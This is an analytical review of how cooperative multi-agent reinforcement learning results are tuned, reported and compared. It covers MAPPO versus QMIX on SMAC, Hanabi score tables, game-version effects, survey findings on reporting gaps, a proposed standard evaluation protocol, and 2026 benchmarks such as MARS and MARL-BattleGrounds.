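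Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, compared MAPPO and IPPO with other methods on all 23 SMAC maps, in Hanabi, in a football simulator and in simple two-dimensional navigation tasks. They re-implemented QMIX and tuned it with a grid search as large as the one for MAPPO, and they checked that it matched or exceeded its published results. On SMAC, each figure is a median over six seeds. The two studies disagree sharply about MAPPO on the hardest maps:

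| Map | IPPO, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues | MAPPO, as they quote it from concurrent work | IPPO, Yu and colleagues | MAPPO, Yu and colleagues | QMIX, Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 80% | 0% | 98% | 100% | 84% |
| 6h vs 8z | 60% | 9% | 84% | 88% | 9% |
| 3s5z vs 3s6z | 90% | 80% | 83% | 84% | 83% |

A critic with global information appears harmful in the first two columns but makes little difference in Yu and colleagues' results. The most likely cause of this discrepancy is the critic's input. SMAC's global state omits agent-specific details, such as which actions each agent can currently take. Yu and colleagues found that this state alone did badly on the harder maps, and that joining all the agents' observations was worse still, because the input grows with the size of the team. Adding each agent's own observation to the global state worked well. Schroeder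 de Witt and colleagues trained their own version with a critic that sees the full state, and it also did much worse than IPPO on hard maps. Both results could therefore be correct for the critics that were tested.

Yu and colleagues identified other details with large effects:

- **Reuse of data.** In single-agent control tasks, PPO users often split each batch into 32 or 64 parts and pass over it tens of times. With only four parts, MAPPO failed on every map Yu and colleagues selected for the test, and using the whole batch at once was best on 22 of 23 maps. Fifteen passes were too many on difficult maps. Each extra pass changes an agent's behaviour further before its teammates can adapt to it.
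- **Value normalisation.** In one navigation task, total rewards range from below −200 to 0. The critic learns more reliably when its targets are rescaled by a running mean and standard deviation.
- **Dead units.** A unit that dies early still receives the team's reward. Yu and colleagues replaced the critic's input for dead units with zeros plus the unit's identity number, so that the critic has one simple case to learn instead of many rare ones.
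- **Shared networks.** With one network for all agents, MAPPO won 91% of games on MMM2. With a separate network for each agent, it won 13%.

Yu and colleagues suspect that PPO was rare in multi-agent research partly because users carried over tuning habits from single-agent tasks. This matches what Rudolph and colleagues found for the entropy coefficient in hidden-information games.

But equal tuning did not settle the comparison with QMIX. On 6h vs 8z, QMIX won 9% of games for Yu and colleagues and at least 84% for Hu and colleagues after tuning. Yu and colleagues' grid covered settings such as the learning rate and network architecture, but their appendix lists the length of the exploration phase among the settings they held constant. Hu and colleagues found that phase to be critical on this map. Other differences in the code may have contributed, but a grid of the same size clearly does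 not give QMIX an equal chance if it leaves out the setting that matters. In the football results, QMIX scored in 3% to 16% of attempts and MAPPO in 66% to 95%, and this gap could likewise come from the algorithm or from the grid.

In Hanabi, Yu and colleagues copied the scores of the older methods from an earlier paper. The choice between average and best runs changes the picture:

| Players | Measure | MAPPO | IPPO | SAD | VDN |
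|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | average | 23.89 | 24.00 | 23.87 | 23.83 |
| 4 | average | 23.57 | 22.52 | 23.27 | 23.03 |
| 4 | best seed | 23.71 | 23.06 | 23.81 | 23.79 |
| 5 | average | 23.04 | 20.75 | 22.06 | 21.28 |
| 5 | best seed | 23.16 | 22.54 | 23.01 | 21.80 |

SAD is a Q-learning method designed for Hanabi. With five players, MAPPO leads it by almost a point on average but by only 0.15 in their best runs. With four players, the order reverses. MAPPO's advantage in these larger games comes mostly from fewer failed runs. IPPO falls behind as the number of players grows, so a critic with access to the hidden cards seems to help in Hanabi.

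### Did game versions make win rates incomparable?

Researchers have used different versions of StarCraft II. Hu and colleagues used version 4.10 and warn that their results are not directly comparable with earlier work on version 4.6, which Schroeder de Witt and colleagues used. A game update can change how strong a unit is or how the built-in AI behaves, and either change would shift every win rate on a map.

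The warning is justified, but the change of version doesn't explain QMIX's improvement. According to Hu and colleagues, the original SMAC paper reported a 0% win rate for QMIX on three super hard maps. On the newer version, QMIX with default settings still won almost no games on three such maps, so the increase to 93% or more came from the settings.

Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, compared the win rates that different papers reported for QMIX on the map MMM2. They found that game version and length of training explained some of the spread, but papers that matched on both, and on every other detail they reported, still reported different win rates. Details that the papers left out must account for the rest. None of these studies ran the same program on both game versions, which would measure the version's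 effect by itself.

Comparisons within one paper are safe as long as every algorithm ran on the same version. It is unsafe to compare against numbers copied from another paper, but this is common. For example, Yu and colleagues took their figures for RODE, a strong method from 2020, from the RODE paper.

### EPyMARL's tuning protocol

Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, compared nine algorithms on 25 tasks from two matrix games and four larger environments: SMAC, navigation tasks, a foraging game (LBF) and a simulated robot warehouse (RWARE). They released their code as EPyMARL, an extension of PyMARL, the library that came with SMAC.

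For each environment, they picked one task and ran a grid search on it for every algorithm, with three seeds per configuration. They then ran each algorithm's configuration with the highest evaluation return on all tasks in that environment, with five seeds. This takes far less compute than tuning every task, and it tests whether settings carry over. But the chosen task may not represent the others. For SMAC they tuned on 3s5z, an easy map on which Hu and colleagues' default and tuned versions of QMIX both won every game. If most configurations do well on the tuning task, the search can't identify those that would also do well on a harder map.

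Papoudakis and colleagues also trained methods like PPO for ten times as many steps as methods with a replay memory, using 40 million steps against 4 million in SMAC. They argue that PPO is less efficient per step because it discards its data after each update, but that it is not generally slower to run. Yu and colleagues instead gave both kinds of method the same number of steps. The extra steps are reasonable when simulation takes little compute, but they favor PPO too much when each game takes a lot. This difference can affect comparisons of rankings between the two studies.

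For each algorithm, they report the highest average return at any of 41 evaluations during training and the average over all 41. Publishing both is useful because the maximum alone doesn't show whether a policy later collapses.

### What papers leave out

Gorsane and colleagues annotated 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning, published between 2016 and 2022. A third gave no measure of uncertainty. Many did not report how often agents were evaluated or how many games each evaluation included. About 40% of the papers from 2021 had no ablation study, an experiment that removes parts of a method one at a time to find out which ones matter.

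They also showed that the choice of maps can change which algorithm looks better. SMAC's developers had published the raw data from their original experiments, which covered 14 maps with five runs each. Across all 14 maps, QMIX beat VDN. When Gorsane and colleagues kept only two easy, two medium and two hard maps, a typical selection in the literature, QMIX's advantage disappeared and VDN learned faster.

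The six maps include corridor and 6h vs 8z, where neither method won a game in the original experiments, and two others on which Hu and colleagues' default QMIX won every game. Only the remaining two maps leave much room for a difference between the methods. There are 3,003 ways to choose six maps out of 14, so authors who choose after seeing their results can easily pick a set that favors their method, even unintentionally.

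Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues (2023), in *How much can change in a year?*, extended the survey with 29 papers from April to December 2022:

| Reporting practice | Earlier papers | 2022 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Report the number of evaluation games | 75% (in 2021) | 63% |
| Give no measure of spread | 33.8% | 31% |
| Do not say how they averaged results | not stated | 20% |

The wording around the second row is ambiguous, but the 33.8% most likely counts papers with no measure of spread, since it is close to the third that Gorsane and colleagues found. The fall from 75% to 63% is a difference of only three or four papers, so it is weak evidence that reporting got worse. It is better evidence that the first survey had no quick effect, though most of these papers were probably under way before that survey appeared. Published win rates for QMIX also still varied widely on all but the easy maps.

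Gorsane and colleagues suspected that the field had overfitted to SMAC, because by 2021 the best published win rates on most popular maps were close to 100%. SMAC's developers later found that the original battles vary so little that agents can win many of them by memorising a sequence of moves, without looking at the enemy. They released SMACv2, which adds randomness, to fix this. A high SMAC win rate is therefore weaker evidence of teamwork than it appears.

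### A standard evaluation protocol

Gorsane and colleagues proposed a default procedure that any cooperative study could follow:

1. Train for 2 million steps, or 20 million for methods like PPO that do not reuse old data.
2. Train each algorithm ten times on each task, with different seeds.
3. Every 10,000 steps, play 32 evaluation games. Record the average return and any measure specific to the game, such as the win rate, with a 95% confidence interval.
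4. Take the best joint policy found during training and play 320 new games with it.
5. Rescale the results on each task to run from 0 to 1, using the lowest and highest returns of any algorithm on that task.
6. Combine all runs and tasks into an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores. To get a 95% interval, resample the runs within each task many times and recompute the mean each time. Add the probability that one algorithm beats another and a plot of the whole distribution of scores.
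7. Publish the hyperparameters, code-level details, computing requirements, tuning procedure, raw data and code.

The fourth step removes the selection bias from picking the best of the 200 evaluations in a run of 2 million steps. With 320 new games, the standard error at a 50% win rate also falls from about 9 percentage points to about 3.

The interquartile mean reduces the influence of a few extreme runs, but it can hide failures. Suppose eight runs score 0, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.90, 0.95, 1 and 1. The ordinary mean is 0.80, while the interquartile mean is 0.90 because it excludes the failed run. Someone who can train only once would want to know about that failure, so the plot of the whole distribution is an important part of the protocol.

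Rescaling also makes an algorithm's score depend on which other algorithms are included. If two algorithms earn 18 and 19 on a task, their normalised scores are 0 and 1. If a third algorithm that earns 10 is added, the first two score 0.89 and 1. Normalised scores from different papers are therefore not comparable unless the papers include the same algorithms, and a very weak baseline can make a real difference look small.

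The protocol is least specific about tuning. It requires the same compute budget for every baseline and a description of the tuning procedure, but it doesn't specify how many configurations to try or which settings to search. Yu and colleagues' QMIX baseline, which had a 9% win rate on 6h vs 8z, would have met these requirements.

### Shared libraries and shared defaults

Libraries can handle part of the protocol. *BenchMARL* (2023) puts algorithms, tasks and network designs in separate configuration files, so that users can change one and keep the others fixed, and it follows Gorsane and colleagues' reporting format. JaxMARL provides environments and algorithms written in JAX, which run on graphics processors. Its SMAX environment imitates SMAC's battles without running StarCraft II, so results do not depend on the version of the game. Mava, another JAX library, implements algorithms for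 research on larger teams and many environments.

Faster training helps reproducibility because researchers can run more seeds and do more tuning in the same time. Hu and colleagues needed 9 hours to collect 10 million steps of StarCraft. In a 2026 JAX game, MAPPO trains at nearly 30,000 steps per second and completes 10 million steps in under six minutes. The games and hardware differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of JAX, but running ten seeds per algorithm is far more practical at that speed.

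A shared library also spreads its defaults. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) compared 11 algorithms on tasks that include Pistonball and cooperative versions of Atari-style games. Four, including QMIX and MAPPO, ran at EPyMARL's defaults, and the other seven used settings their authors recommended for challenging tasks. The study justifies skipping extensive tuning on the grounds that preliminary runs showed no significant differences and that it reports the best policy across seeds. The second reason is weak because reporting the best policy doesn't make up for poor settings, and it makes every algorithm look better than it does in a typical run.

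*Coordination Matters* (2026) ran MAPPO, IPPO and a simpler relative called MAA2C at EPyMARL's settings, using the same values in every environment without any search. It lightly tuned the learning rate and exploration schedule of its Q-learning methods in one environment. Papoudakis and colleagues had made their comparison fair by tuning separately for each environment, a step that a study using one set of values everywhere omits.

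If many papers reuse the same hyperparameter values, their results will agree and look like replications. A baseline that is weak because of one bad default would lose in all of them. PPO's low entropy coefficients in hidden-information games may be an example.

### Tuning and benchmarks in 2026

*Rethinking Ratio-Based Trust Regions for Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) illustrates how much good practice has changed. It introduces MARS, a variant of MAPPO that replaces clipping with a penalty that grows without limit as an action's probability approaches zero. The comparison uses Mava, covers 47 tasks in eight environments, and reports interquartile means with bootstrap intervals. Each tuning trial used five seeds, and the final results used ten.

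Running 40 trials of MAPPO, each with five seeds of 40 million steps, requires up to 8 billion steps per task. At Hu and colleagues' speed, that would take 300 days.

MARS has an extra setting and got twice as many trials as MAPPO. To check whether this mattered, the study also gave MAPPO separate upper and lower clipping limits and the same 80 trials. This version was still less stable than MARS on the two tasks tested, so the number of trials can't fully explain the difference on those tasks.

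The range of entropy coefficients searched for MAPPO is a bigger concern. MARS scored 0.72 against MAPPO's 0.49 in PaxMen, a maze exploration game, and 0.71 against 0.36 in the robot warehouse. In the other six environments, its lead was 0.09 or less. PaxMen and the warehouse both reward agents that keep exploring, and MARS encourages this by stopping unlikely actions from disappearing from the policy. A larger entropy coefficient would have a similar effect on MAPPO, but the search included only 0, 0.00001 and 0.01. A coefficient of 0.05 or 0.1 might close part of the gap, and testing this would take little compute.

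*MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and colleagues, October 2026) grades 16 multi-agent benchmarks on 22 features, using each benchmark's official releases. Fourteen include baseline algorithms, but only six release trained agents, and none sets aside maps for evaluation. Agents are normally tested on the maps they trained on. The comparison is not independent, because the paper also introduces a new benchmark and gives it full marks on every feature. The grades are still useful because anyone can check them against the releases.

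The benchmark is a battle game between two teams of five, with 42 maps for training, five for validation and five for testing. It includes six baselines adapted from Mava and JaxMARL. The hyperparameter search used 84 runs with three seeds per configuration, so it covered 28 configurations, fewer than five per algorithm on average. Each search run lasted 40 million steps, when every baseline still lost to the scripted opponents. After 250 million steps, IPPO with a memory of past observations beat them in 579 of 600 games. The search therefore chose settings before any method had learned to win, and may have eliminated configurations that start slowly.

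A monthly tournament is meant to keep later results comparable. The organisers train each entry themselves on one graphics card, for at most 255 million steps and 8 hours, and draw the seed for the rating games only after training ends. This rules out copied scores, hidden extra training and favourable map choices, among other ways to skew a comparison.

But they train each entry only once. The confidence intervals around the ratings therefore reflect how much a rating would change if the same trained agents played new games, but not how much it would change with a different training seed. Henderson and colleagues' experiment with ten runs of one algorithm suggests that the variation between seeds can be large. Training each entry with three seeds would take up to 24 hours on one card, which seems practical for a monthly event.
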